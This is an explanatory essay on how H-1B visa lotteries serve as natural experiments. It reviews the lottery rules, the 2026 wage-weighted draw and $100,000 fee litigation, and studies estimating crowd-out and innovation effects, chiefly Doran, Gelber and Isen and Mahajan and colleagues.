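# Visa lotteries as natural experiments: what they show about skilled workers, innovation and leadership in AI

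## How the H-1B lottery works and why it serves as an experiment

The H-1B is a temporary US work visa for jobs that normally require a university degree. An employer applies on behalf of one named worker, who may stay for three years, or usually six with an extension. Congress created the visa in 1990 and set a yearly limit, or cap, on new ones. In most recent years employers have asked for many more visas than the cap allows, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles the applications, holds a lottery to decide which employers may hire the worker they chose.

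Economists have long disagreed about whether skilled immigrants take jobs that other workers would have had, or help the firms that hire them to grow and invent. Comparing firms that hire many immigrants with firms that hire few doesn't settle the question, because those that hire many tend to be growing already. The H-1B lottery avoids this problem because it is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that assigns people or firms to different conditions almost at random. Several teams have compared firms that won the lottery with firms that lost. Some conclude that a visa worker mostly replaces another worker, while others conclude that winning firms expand and innovate. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because forecasting which firms and countries will lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) requires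 some estimate of how much one more skilled immigrant contributes.

### From application to first day at work

The H-1B cap is 85,000 new visas a year. Of these, 65,000 are open to anyone who qualifies and 20,000 are reserved for people with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit or government research bodies are exempt and can hire in any month. Workers who already hold H-1B status are mostly outside the cap too. SHRM, the association of human-resources managers, lists extensions and changes of employer among the petitions that USCIS accepts year-round. The cap therefore mainly restricts a person's first H-1B job at an ordinary company.

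In March, employers register each candidate online and pay a $215 fee per person. USCIS first draws names for 65,000 visas from the whole pool, then draws again for another 20,000 among people with US advanced degrees, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced*. People with those degrees therefore get two chances. A winning employer has ninety days from April 1 to submit a full petition, including a labor condition application, in which it promises the Department of Labor that it will pay at least the going wage. If USCIS approves the petition, a worker already in the country, often a recent graduate, can switch to H-1B status without leaving, while a worker abroad must apply for the visa at a US consulate. The job can begin on October 1, the first day of the government's fiscal year, so the March 2026 lottery is called the lottery for fiscal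 year 2027.

Some people drop out along the way, so USCIS draws more names than it has visas. If too few petitions arrive, it can hold a second draw, but it did not need one in 2026. The immigration lawyers Feng and Quill (2026) report in *USCIS Announces FY2027 H-1B Cap Reached* that the agency declared the cap full on July 17 and that the next chance to enter is in March 2027.

### The lotteries that researchers use

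USCIS used to take petitions in the order they arrived. For fiscal years 2006 and 2007, more petitions arrived on the final day than there were visas left, so USCIS drew lots among that day's arrivals. These lotteries are useful for research because USCIS kept a record of the petitions that lost. But they were small, and the employers in them had filed late in the season, so they may not resemble the employers who filed early.

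The first large lottery took place in April 2007, for fiscal year 2008. About 120,000 petitions arrived in the first two days of filing, nearly twice the 65,000 visas in the main part of the cap, and USCIS selected among all of them at random. It did the same in April 2008. Then the recession cut demand, and for four years employers took months to use up the cap. Large lotteries returned in April 2013 and have taken place every spring since.

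In 2020, online registration replaced mailing a complete petition as the way to enter the lottery. Entering became cheap, and entries rose sharply. NT Lakis, an employment law firm, reports 269,424 eligible registrations for fiscal year 2021 and 758,994 for fiscal year 2024.

### Why chance makes winners and losers comparable

If two software firms of thirty people each enter one candidate and only one firm wins, chance alone decides which. With only two firms, the winner might still happen to have the better product, but across thousands of entries such differences even out, and winners and losers are alike on average in size, growth, management and plans. They are also alike on average in traits that no dataset records, which researchers can't guarantee by matching firms on known traits. If a gap opens between the two groups after the draw, the visa caused it, apart from chance variation,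 whose likely size statisticians can calculate. Researchers can test whether the groups started out alike by comparing their employment and patent counts in the years before the draw.

Many firms enter more than one candidate, and a firm with fifty entries will get more visas than a firm with one because it wants more foreign workers. To isolate luck, researchers usually use a firm's win rate, which is the share of its entries that USCIS selected, or subtract the number of wins it could expect from the number it got. For example, a firm with ten entries in a lottery where 40% win should get four visas. If it gets six, the two extra visas are due to luck, and researchers use only that difference.

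Real lotteries differ from this ideal in several ways, the first being that losing is often temporary. An employer can enter the same person again next spring, and a foreign graduate of a US university can often keep working in the meantime on a student permit, for up to three years after a degree in science or engineering. The lottery changes how long such a worker can stay, but it may not change where they work this year. Each win therefore gives an employer less than one extra visa worker compared with a loss, and the difference shrinks with time.

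Employers that win the lottery do not always get their worker. The employer may never file the petition, USCIS may refuse it, or the candidate may take another job. Researchers should still count these employers as winners. Firms that follow through probably differ from firms that do not, so if these cases were dropped, the comparison would no longer rest on chance alone.

Multiple registrations for the same person make it harder for researchers to compare lottery winners with losers. Under the rules in force until 2024, each extra registration raised a person's odds, according to SHRM. For fiscal year 2024, USCIS counted 408,891 entries on behalf of about 96,000 workers, more than half of all eligible entries, and suspected collusion among several dozen small technology companies, SHRM reported. Firm A may lose while firm B wins with the same person, who then goes to work for B or, if the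 firms are colluding, for A after all. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) changed the unit of the draw from the registration to the person. Entries fell to 470,342 and then 343,981, by NT Lakis's figures, and Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026) puts the average for fiscal year 2026 at 1.01 registrations per person. Older lotteries had a related weakness. The National Law Review's *Were H-1B Electronic Registrations Mistakenly Denied as Duplicates?* dates the ban on several petitions by one employer for the same worker to 2008, after the lottery of April 2007.

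The most awkward gap in the data comes from the large paper lotteries, when USCIS returned losing petitions to employers and kept no usable record of them. Researchers who study those years have to infer which firms lost, typically from labor condition applications, which employers must complete whether or not they later win. But a firm can complete that form and never file a petition, and a single form can cover several workers. A study that relies on these forms will therefore count some firms as losers that never entered the lottery. If those firms didn't file because their plans had collapsed, the losers will look weak for reasons unrelated to visas.

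### The effect of winning, the effect per visa and crowd-out

Lottery studies report two quantities that are easy to confuse. The effect of winning is the average difference between winners and losers, whether or not anyone used the visa. The effect per visa divides this by the extra visa workers that winning produced:

effect per visa = (difference in the outcome between winners and losers) ÷ (difference in visa workers between winners and losers)

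The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose every firm enters one candidate in the lottery. A year later, 85 of every 100 winning firms employ an H-1B worker whose visa was subject to the lottery, and so do 15 of every 100 losing firms, which tried again or found another candidate. Winning has therefore raised the number of visa workers by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 per firm. Suppose also that winning firms employ 30.35 people on average and losing firms employ 30.00, so winning raises total employment by 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by 0.7 gives an effect of 0.5 jobs per visa. If total employment rises by only 0.5 for each additional visa worker, firms must employ 0.5 fewer other workers on average. This reduction in other workers per additional visa worker is called crowd-out, and it equals one minus the effect per visa.

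| Effect per visa on total employment | Crowd-out | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The visa worker comes on top of everyone else |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Two visa workers replace one other worker |
| 0 | 1 | Each visa worker replaces one other worker |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | The firm ends up smaller than if it had lost |

An effect above 1 is also possible. It would mean that the visa worker led the firm to take on others.

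The division assumes that winning the lottery affects a firm only through the visa workers it brings. If losing firms respond by opening an office abroad, for example, some of the measured difference comes from that response. The result also describes only the visas that depended on the draw, so it does not apply to a firm that would have found a way to employ its candidate regardless.

Division also magnifies statistical noise. Real firms gain and lose people for many reasons, so in practice the 0.35 in the invented example might have a standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, of 0.5. The effect per visa of 0.5 would then have a standard error of about 0.7, and the conventional 95% range would run from roughly −0.9 to 1.9. With a range that wide, researchers could not tell whether the visa worker completely replaced another worker or brought other jobs along. The problem is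 worst in big companies, where headcount changes by hundreds in a year and the effect of a single visa is hard to detect, which is one reason researchers often focus on small firms.

Even a precise estimate of crowd-out leaves open whether the "other worker" is a US citizen, a permanent resident, or another foreigner on a different visa, because payroll data seldom separate these groups. Crowd-out within a firm is also not the same as unemployment, since the person the firm did not hire may well be working somewhere else. Comparing winners with losers also misses any effect common to both. The gap between them overstates what the visa added to the economy when a winner takes customers from a loser, and understates it when a winner's new idea spreads to the loser.

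### Patents and citations as measures of innovation

To study innovation instead of jobs, researchers use the same fraction with a different numerator, most commonly patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, generally until twenty years after filing. It lists the inventors and usually the company that owns the rights, so researchers can match it to a firm in the lottery. A plain count gives trivial and important patents the same weight, so researchers also count citations, the references that later patents make to earlier ones. They reason that an invention many others build on was probably important.

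Both measures miss a lot of innovation. Firms keep many inventions secret, particularly in software, and publish others without patenting them. Some file patents mainly for use in lawsuits. An examiner may take two years or more to review an application, and citations accumulate for another decade, so a study that stops early will count few of them. For lottery research, the worst problem may be that most small firms never patent anything. When nearly every firm in a sample has no patents, the result depends on a handful of firms, and a finding of "no effect" may only mean that there was little to detect.

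### Studying places and whole industries: the shift-share design

A lottery between firms cannot show how a larger national inflow affects a city, an industry or a country. To study that, economists mainly use the shift-share design, which predicts how strongly a national change will affect a place or a firm from its earlier reliance on immigrants. To use invented numbers again, if a city was home to 2% of the country's foreign-born engineers in 1990, and a later change in the cap brings in 50,000 more, the predicted inflow for that city is 1,000. The researcher then tests whether places with large predicted inflows went on to have higher wages or more patents than places with small ones. Using the predicted inflow instead of the actual one excludes immigrants who came because the city was booming. Comparing whole cities also captures the spread of ideas and customers between firms, which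 a lottery comparison misses. But the method requires a stronger assumption, that places with many foreign engineers in 1990 would otherwise have developed like the rest. San Jose is an obvious reason to doubt this, because it had the semiconductor and internet industries as well as the engineers.

### The weighted lottery of 2026

Until 2025, pay did not affect a candidate's odds. The lottery of March 2026 was the first in which more senior and better-paid workers had better odds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026). The Department of Labor sorts wages for each occupation and area into four levels. A candidate whose offered salary reaches only Level I now gets one ticket, and each higher level adds one, up to four at Level IV. The 2024 rule still applies, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, so USCIS can select each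 person only once. Four tickets therefore do not quite quadruple the odds. If one ticket gave a 20% chance (an invented figure), four would give about 59%.

As of late July, SHRM noted, USCIS had not released complete data on registrations and selections. The agency received 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the 343,981 of the year before. Feng and Quill report a 37% fall because they compare 211,600 with 336,153, which probably counts people instead of registrations. The Pioneer's *H-1B visa registrations drop 38.5% in FY 2027* quotes the agency's statement that 17.7% of selected registrations were at the lowest wage level and that 71.5% of the people selected had a US master's degree or higher, up from 57%.

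Most of that rise in advanced degrees seems to come from a change in who entered the lottery, before USCIS drew any names, rather than from the weights. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), a law firm's bulletin for employers, reports figures that the administration gave in September. The share of registrations filed under the advanced-degree part of the cap rose from 45.1% to 66.1%. If these figures cover the same two years as those for winners, the advanced-degree share rose by 21 percentage points among entrants and by about 15 among winners. Registrations from large outsourcing companies, which supply information-technology staff to other firms, fell by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055.

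With weighting, chance now operates only among applicants with the same weight, and a study that ignored this could go badly wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are equally many firms offering Level IV pay and Level I pay. The Level IV firms add five workers a year whether or not they win, and the Level I firms add one. If 60% of the Level IV firms and 20% of the Level I firms win, winners will add four workers on average and losers about 2.3. The visa will seem to have created 1.7 jobs per winning firm when it created none.

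In principle, researchers can correct for the unequal odds by comparing winners with losers at the same wage level, and by separating out holders of US advanced degrees, who get a second chance in the draw. This divides the lottery into eight smaller ones. Alternatively, they can calculate each applicant's odds and give more weight to winners who were unlikely to win and losers who were unlikely to lose. Both methods require the wage level and degree of every applicant, including the losers, and there will be few losers to study wherever the odds of winning are high. An average across winners under the new rules will also describe better-paid workers than an average under the old rules, so a study of the 2026 lottery may differ from a study of the 2007 lottery because the rules of the draw changed.

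The weights may change again. In March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed raising the entry-level wage from about the 17th percentile of local pay in an occupation to the 34th, and raising the higher levels too, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), a news agency's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. Under the proposal, a salary that earns two tickets today might earn only one.

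### The $100,000 fee and the proposed $103,265 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation that imposed a one-time $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. It covered workers who would get their visas at a consulate abroad. Workers already in the United States who changed status, extended their stay or moved to a new employer were exempt, unless USCIS found that they had to collect a visa abroad.

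Two sets of challengers sued over President Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, with opposite results. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities lost in the lower court, which held that Congress had given the president broad authority to restrict the entry of foreigners. Their appeal was fast-tracked, according to the National Law Review. A group of 20 states won on June 8, 2026, when Judge Leo Sorokin of the federal district court in Massachusetts struck down the policy as an unlawful tax, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. A temporary stay soon suspended the ruling. On June 18, the government asked the First Circuit Court of Appeals to keep it suspended during the appeal, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. The court refused on July 24. Clark Hill explained that the court thought the government was unlikely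 to win because Congress had not clearly authorized a fee of that size. The refusal put Sorokin's ruling back into force nationwide, and Barnes & Thornburg advised clients in *First Circuit Denies Government’s Request to Stay Decision* (2026) that employers no longer had to pay the fee.

On September 18, 2026, Trump renewed the one-year proclamation until September 21, 2027, although the courts had blocked it. An executive order issued the same day directs agencies to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of comparable US workers when they review its H-1B applications, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Tightens H-1B Scrutiny Over US Layoffs, Renews $100,000 Visa Fee*. The renewal did not revive collection of the fee. The Congressional Research Service's October 14 report still listed it as temporarily blocked by litigation. The government's appeal in the Massachusetts case concerns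 the merits and could restore the fee. Federal courts disagree, and Ogletree Deakins considers Supreme Court review possible.

In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security also proposed a rule, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), that would charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, including those for holders of US advanced degrees, on top of all existing fees. The department presents the charge as a way to recover part of the cost of running the legal immigration system, and it relies on a statute about immigration fees instead of the president's power to restrict entry. Unlike the proclamation, the rule would also cover foreign graduates who are already in the country. It was still a proposal in the October report. A wider overhaul of the program had also gone to the White House for review, according to IANS's *US prepares wider overhaul of H-1B visas* (2026).

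The administration cites the past year as proof that its measures work. It reports a 97% fall in new H-1B visa applications at consulates and more than 700 petitions approved after payment of the $100,000 fee. The Legal 500 bulletin adds that, between September 2025 and June 2026, the unemployment rate of recent college graduates went from 5.8% to 5.7% and their underemployment rate from 41.8% to 42.0%. None of these figures measures the effect of a visa, because the fee and the weighted draw arrived within months of each other, in a labor market that was changing anyway, and no randomly chosen group of employers was exempt from the changes.

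However, fees change what the lottery can measure. Employers pay when they file a petition, after the draw, so a $100,000 fee gives winners a strong reason to drop out. In 2026, petitions were due June 30, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so employers with a winning candidate abroad had to decide without knowing whether the fee would stand. If many dropped out, winning will have produced fewer extra visa workers than in earlier years, and its effect will look small even if each visa matters as much as before. Measuring the effect per visa corrects for the smaller number, but the result will describe employers who thought a particular worker was worth $100,000 on top of the salary, and they are unlikely to be typical of the firms that entered the lottery in 2007.

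## The case that an extra visa replaces another worker

Supporters of the H-1B argue that its holders have skills employers can't find any other way. Bill Gates told Congress in 2008 that Microsoft hired four more people to support each new visa worker, a claim the economists Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen quote in *The Effect of High-Skilled Immigration on Patenting and Employment* (2014).

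A firm applies for a visa when it expects the worker to raise its profit, and a worker can do that by being as good as the next candidate for slightly lower pay. Heavy demand for visas therefore doesn't show that employers have nobody else to hire. If similar workers are available, a firm that loses the lottery will hire one of them, and a year later it will have as many employees and patents as a firm that won. If the skills are rare, the losing firm will have one fewer employee than the winner, and perhaps several fewer if Gates was right.

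The lottery results mostly fit the view that similar workers are available. In *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022) conclude that one more visa crowds out about 1.5 other workers and has at most a modest effect on innovation. Their December 2021 revision of the paper (Doran, Gelber and Isen 2021) gives the details behind these conclusions.

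### Government records of winners and losers

Doran and colleagues use the small lotteries of fiscal years 2006 and 2007, for which records of the losers survive. Each year had a regular lottery and one for holders of US advanced degrees.

| Lottery | Applications | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, regular | 2,687 | 103 | 3.8% |
| 2006, advanced degree | 306 | 51 | 17% |
| 2007, regular | 3,954 | 3,863 | 98% |
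| 2007, advanced degree | 296 | 163 | 55% |

In total, 2,750 firms submitted 7,243 applications, of which 4,180 won. The 300 firms that took part in both years count twice, which makes 3,050 observations. The lotteries produced less random variation than one might expect from these totals, because nearly all applications in each regular lottery had the same result. Much of the evidence therefore comes from 103 applications that won in one year when nearly all others lost, and 91 that lost the next year when nearly all others won.

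Employers could not have manipulated the lotteries. Nobody knew which day the cap would fill, and USCIS had never held H-1B lotteries before and did not announce these ones in advance. Before the lotteries, winning and losing employers had similar employment, patents, pay and profits.

Doran and colleagues used employers' tax numbers to find each firm's quarterly headcount in Internal Revenue Service records. Patent records lack those numbers, so the researchers matched patents to firms by name and checked the matches by hand. They found 392 firms with patents and 63 doubtful cases, which they treated as having no patents. Counting the doubtful cases as matches gave similar results.

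The applications in these lotteries made up only 4.3% of capped visas in the two years, according to Doran, Gelber and Isen (2015), an earlier version of the paper. Firms in the lotteries were larger and more likely to have patented than firms that filed sooner, and they applied for workers with more advanced degrees and higher salaries. If anything, one would expect visas to increase innovation more at these firms than at H-1B employers generally.

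### The equation, outliers and firm size

For each firm, Doran and colleagues calculate the number of wins due to luck:

U = w − pn

Here *w* is the number of applications the firm won, *n* the number it submitted, and *p* the share of all applications selected in that lottery. They then estimate

Y = β₀ + β₁U + ε

where *Y* is an outcome such as employment and *ε* stands for everything else that affects it. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of winning one more visa by luck. The main estimates also adjust for the firm's outcome before the lottery and for its expected wins, *pn*.

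A lucky lottery win produces about 0.88 approved visas, so the study divides the effect of winning by 0.88 to get the effect per visa. It also subtracts one from the employment estimates to exclude the visa worker, so a result of −1 means that each extra visa worker replaces one other worker.

The average firm in the sample had 1,878 employees and the median firm had 31, so a few giant companies could hide the effect of the visas. Doran and colleagues therefore prefer median regression, which estimates how a lottery win changes the median outcome instead of the average. They also estimate the effect on the average after capping extreme values. Among firms with 10 or fewer employees, for example, growth of more than 22 employees counts as 22. They report separate results for firms with up to 10 employees, about a quarter of the sample, and for firms with up to 30, about half.

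Both methods could miss a rare firm that grew quickly because of one exceptional hire. Doran and colleagues therefore tested whether lottery winners were more likely to be among the 5% of firms that grew most. For the smallest firms, the estimated effect of a win on that probability was −2.7 percentage points, with a 95% range from −6.8 to 1.4. They found no evidence that winning produced more of these fast-growing firms, but the range includes increases of up to 1.4 points, which would be meaningful compared with a base rate of 5%.

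### Crowd-out of about 1.5 workers

The table gives crowd-out in the first year of the visa, with 95% ranges in parentheses. The median column is per lottery win and the other column is per approved visa, but the distinction matters little because most wins led to a visa.

| Employees before the lottery | Median regression | Average, extreme values limited |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 1.52 (0.89 to 2.15) | 2.10 (0.32 to 3.88) |
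| 30 or fewer | 1.36 (0.63 to 2.09) | 2.26 (0.29 to 4.25) |
| All firms | 2.05 (0.43 to 3.67) | 3.41 (−11.94 to 18.76) |

In small firms, every range excludes zero, so visa workers replaced other workers to some extent. But every range also includes 1, and Doran and colleagues accept that they cannot reject one-for-one replacement. The figure of 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that winning makes a firm smaller, but much better evidence against Gates's claim, at least for small firms. In the smallest firms, total employment changed by −0.52 per win, with a range from −1.15 to 0.11. Even at the top of that range, nine wins added only about one job.

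This estimate has not changed since 2014, but Doran and colleagues have changed how they describe it. They originally reported −0.52 and concluded that visa workers "at least partially replace other workers in the same firm". By 2021 they were subtracting the visa worker, which turned −0.52 into −1.52, and they put "about 1.5" in the abstract. A reader who compares only the abstracts might think new data had strengthened the finding.

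Doran and colleagues suggest that one visa worker may replace more than one other person by working longer hours, perhaps because visa workers need the employer's help to get permanent residence. Pay per employee doesn't rise, as it should if one full-time visa worker were replacing several part-timers. Firms that lost the lottery also seem to have used outside help, which doesn't appear in headcount. Across all firms, winning lowered the probability of hiring any contractors by 5.4 percentage points (1.9 to 8.8).

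The estimates suggest that new visa workers replaced, at least in part, other foreigners, who made up 56% of the workforce in these firms. The estimated effect on US citizens is close to zero. However, the tax data record only a person's latest citizenship, so a visa worker who later naturalized counts as a citizen throughout, which would hide some displacement of citizens. A second measure, which uses Social Security numbers to estimate who was born abroad, gives similar results but is also rough.

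Some of the "other workers" may be the visa candidates themselves. If a firm lost the lottery but kept the same graduate on a student work permit, its headcount would match a winning firm's, and the comparison would show crowd-out even though nobody had lost a job. Doran and colleagues think this was uncommon, because the permits then lasted only 12 months and most candidates were not eligible for a student visa. They can't rule it out, because the tax data don't identify individual applicants.

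The results are also inconclusive for the most educated candidates. Only 134 firms with 30 or fewer employees belong to the advanced-degree group, and the estimated crowd-out there is 0.48, with a range from −1.55 to 2.51. Each visa worker could therefore be bringing in one or two others or replacing two.

### Patents and the research tax credit

Because most firms have no patents, and zero has no logarithm, Doran and colleagues transform the yearly number of patents *Y* into

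ln(Y + √(1 + Y²))

This behaves like a logarithm when *Y* is large, and they interpret the estimates as percentages. In firms with ten or fewer employees, the estimated effect of a win through the eighth year after the lottery is 0.00026, with a range from −0.0042 to 0.0047. On that interpretation, the top of the range is a 0.47% increase in patenting. The upper limit is 1.3% for firms with up to 30 employees and 1.9% for firms of all sizes.

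Those percentages are misleading for small firms. The transformation barely changes counts near zero, leaving no patents at 0 and turning one patent into 0.88. If a win moves a few firms from no patents to one, an estimate of 0.0047 means about 0.005 extra patents a year (0.0047 ÷ 0.88). Doran and colleagues put the average in this group at 0.0098 patents a year, so the data are consistent with an increase of roughly 50%, rather than 0.5%.

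The 2014 version also gives estimates in ordinary patent counts, which avoid the difficulty. For firms with ten or fewer employees, Doran and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than 0.057 patents per visa over seven years, or about one patent for every 18 visas. That limit is tight in absolute terms, but it would be a 30% increase over the average for such firms, which was 0.027 patents a year in that version.

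For small firms, the lottery shows that an extra visa yields very few patents, if any, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a firm's inventiveness. For firms of all sizes, the estimate is 10.1 extra patents per visa over seven years, with a range from −15.1 to 35.3. That result neither detects an effect on patents nor rules out a large one in either direction.

Counting citations instead of patents doesn't reveal an effect either. Doran and colleagues also don't detect one when they limit the lottery sample to firms that had patented before, which are the most likely to invent something. Their estimate for these firms is −0.057 on the transformed scale, but the range runs from −0.30 to 0.19, so a considerable change in either direction is possible.

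The federal research tax credit provides a check that doesn't depend on patents, since corporations claim it for research spending. In the smallest firms, a lottery win changed the yearly probability of claiming the credit by an estimated −1.1 percentage points (−2.5 to 0.4). Only 1.3% of these firms claimed it in a typical year, so even the 0.4-point increase at the top of that range would raise the rate by almost a third. Across all firms, the estimate is an increase of 1.6 points (−1.8 to 4.9), against a base of 9.9%. The estimates for the amount claimed are also indistinguishable from zero. As with patents, the results show no sign of a benefit, but they are too imprecise to rule out a useful one.

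### Pay and profits

If visa workers replace others and the firm invents no more, employers presumably want them for another reason, most obviously that they cost less. In 2014, Doran and colleagues mentioned their results on pay and profits only in a footnote, as too imprecise to be informative. The 2015 version added a full analysis of pay, profits and the research credit, which the 2021 revision kept. Doran and colleagues still report the findings in the introduction to a March 2022 discussion paper, but the abstract of the published article omits them.

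In the 2021 tables, a visa lottery win lowers annual payroll per employee by $4,861 in firms with ten or fewer employees (range $168 to $9,553). In firms with up to 30 employees, the reduction is $2,725, and the range includes zero. Annual profits rise by $11,469 in firms with up to 30 employees (range $201 to $22,736). In firms with ten or fewer, the estimated rise is $6,519, but the true effect could easily be zero. All amounts are in 2014 dollars.

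The pay estimate looks too large to take literally. The median firm in the smallest group had six employees. For one replacement to lower average pay there by $4,861, the visa worker would have to earn about $29,000 less than the person replaced, yet median pay per employee in these firms was under $39,000. The true effect, if there is one, is probably nearer the bottom of the range. Doran and colleagues call these results more speculative than the rest, and their other methods don't consistently reproduce them.

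### Four other comparisons

By 2021, Doran and colleagues had added four comparisons that cover more firms but rely on stronger assumptions. The table shows crowd-out per visa, based on averages with no cap on extreme values.

| Comparison | 10 or fewer employees | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Application dates | 1.46 (0.54 to 2.38) | 29.89 (−22.25 to 82.04) |
| 2008 lottery, proxy losers | 0.78 (0.73 to 0.83) | 0.64 (−0.14 to 1.42) |
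| Shift-share, cap changes | 1.24 (1.08 to 1.41) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.41) |
| Firm fixed effects | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.96) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.30) |

The comparison by application date, known as a regression discontinuity, uses the same two years. Firms that filed just before the cap filled almost always got their visas, while those that filed on the last day entered the lottery. Doran and colleagues compare firms within 20 days of that point and adjust for any trend by filing date. Nobody knew when the cap would fill, so filing a few days late was close to accidental. This is the most convincing of the additions for small firms, but it is useless for large ones.

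For the fiscal 2008 lottery, Doran and colleagues had to infer the losers from labor condition applications. There were 1.63 of these forms for every petition, which means that many of the apparent losers never entered the lottery. If business was bad at the firms that never entered, the true crowd-out would be higher than the estimated 0.78.

The shift-share estimates use the fall in the cap from 195,000 in 2003 to 65,000 in 2004, and its partial recovery to 85,000 afterwards. Firms that had hired many new visa workers in 2003, relative to their size the year before, were more exposed to the cut. But these firms were probably growing fast. If they kept growing while visas became scarce, their employment would rise as visas fell, and this would look like crowd-out even if there were none. Doran and colleagues adjust for different trends among firms of different initial size, which only partly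 solves the problem.

The regressions with firm fixed effects compare each firm with itself in years when it received more or fewer new visas. This controls for lasting differences between firms, such as better management, but not for changes within a firm, such as a new contract that leads it to hire both visa workers and others. A contract like that would make crowd-out look smaller than it is.

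The agreement among the four methods is less reassuring than it seems, because each one estimates the effect on total employment and then subtracts one. A method that failed to detect any effect would therefore give a crowd-out of exactly 1. Three of the four match company names by computer, and just under 15% of visas in the approval records had no match. Errors like these tend to pull the estimated effect on total employment towards zero, and therefore crowd-out towards 1. The estimates from the 2006 and 2007 lotteries are much less vulnerable, because tax numbers link the firms and the records show who won.

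The added comparisons mostly give estimates near zero for the effect of visas on patents, and some are precise even for firms that had patented before. But the shift-share result depends on adjusting for trends. Without that adjustment, Doran and colleagues find that visas increase patenting, as earlier studies of cap changes did. They suggest that those studies may have failed to separate the effect of visas from other changes over time, but acknowledge that the earlier results may not depend on the adjustment in the same way.

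### Why firms that hire visa workers look so successful

Firms that hired at least one new H-1B worker between 2003 and 2008 had a median of 20 employees, compared with 4 for all US firms. They added about 3.2 employees a year, compared with 0.2, and had 2.17 patents a year, compared with 0.07. Doran and colleagues conclude that visas did not cause these gaps. They think ambitious, growing firms are more likely to apply for visas and would have grown and patented more anyway.

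The lottery estimates are precise enough to support most of this conclusion for small firms, though they can't rule out a sizable percentage effect on those firms' patents. Among firms with ten or fewer employees, those that hired visa workers averaged 0.10 patents a year, compared with 0.007 for all firms of that size. Based on the 2014 counts, one extra visa could plausibly add at most 0.0081 patents a year. Extra visas could therefore explain the whole gap only if a firm with at most ten employees had more than eleven extra visa workers.

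## The case that an extra visa helps firms grow and innovate

A firm can replace a lost visa candidate only if it can find someone with similar skills. Suppose a start-up with eight employees is developing software that reads medical scans, and only one candidate knows how to make it run on hospital equipment. If the start-up loses the lottery and finds nobody else with that skill, the product comes out late, the firm delays hiring salespeople and support staff, and its investors may lose patience. A company with 5,000 employees can usually move an engineer from another project instead.

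Mandelman, Mehra and Shen (2024) argue in *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* that small technology companies often need skills so specialized that they can't always find a "second-choice" employee in the United States. The paper cites a founder whose company's survival depended on building "complex software faster and better than companies that are orders of magnitude larger".

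Founders have as much to gain from this argument as Bill Gates had from his, but lotteries can test it. If the argument is right, winning should matter most to small firms, and winning firms should hire people besides the visa worker. If employers mainly want cheap labor, the benefits should go to firms that pay their visa workers little.

### Reconstructing the losers of April 2007

In *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) study the April 2007 lottery, in which each of the 123,480 applications had a 52.64% chance of being selected. The separate cap for people with US advanced degrees did not fill until the end of April, so it needed no lottery.

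USCIS kept records of the winners, and Mahajan and colleagues find 64,723 winning petitions in them, very close to the 65,000 visas available. To estimate how many applications each firm submitted, they start with labor condition applications and narrow them down in four steps:

1. They keep forms filed between March 1 and April 3, 2007, when employers were preparing for the lottery.
2. They keep forms with a job starting about six months later. Universities and other exempt employers often asked for earlier dates.
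3. They subtract each firm's petitions for renewals and other purposes outside the lottery, which require the same form.
4. They drop firms whose wins and forms are an unlikely match. A firm with seven forms and no wins, for example, would have had a probability of (1 − 0.5264)⁷, or about 0.5%, if it had really entered seven candidates. Mahajan and colleagues exclude any combination with a probability below 1%.

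After three steps, the researchers still had 182,951 estimated applications, far more than the lottery received. The fourth step cut the number to 78,080, and they used the remaining applications to calculate each firm's win rate.

The last step can't catch every mistake, because more than half of the employers had a single form, and a firm with one form and no win may have lost the lottery or never applied. In the final sample, firms won 32,170 of 73,180 estimated applications, or 44%, while the true odds were 53%. Unless the record matching missed some wins, roughly one in six of these estimated applications never entered the lottery.

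### Following the same firms before and after the draw

Because some apparent losers may not have applied, Mahajan and colleagues use an event study, which tracks how the gap between winners and losers changes over time, rather than only comparing the two groups after the lottery. Their main data come from the Census Bureau, which links employers' quarterly payroll records to each worker's age, birthplace and education. These records cover about 13,500 of the lottery firms, in 25 states, from 2002 to 2011. A second Census dataset has the revenue, payroll and total employment of about 20,000 lottery firms nationwide. Those firms employed 16 million people in 2006, about 13% of private employment outside farming.

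The equation is

Yⱼₜ = Σ β_τ Wⱼ 1(t = τ) + γXⱼₜ + αⱼ + αₖₜ + εⱼₜ

*Y* is an outcome for firm *j* in quarter *t*, such as employment, and *W* is the firm's win rate. The term 1(t = τ) equals one in quarter *τ* and zero in all others, so each quarter has its own coefficient β. The term αⱼ removes lasting differences between firms, and αₖₜ removes anything that affected all of industry *k* in that quarter. The industry adjustment matters because a recession began months after the draw. *X* lets firms of different initial sizes follow different paths. Each β measures how much the gap in *Y* between a firm with a win rate of one and a firm with a win rate of zero has changed since the first quarter of 2007, just before the lottery.

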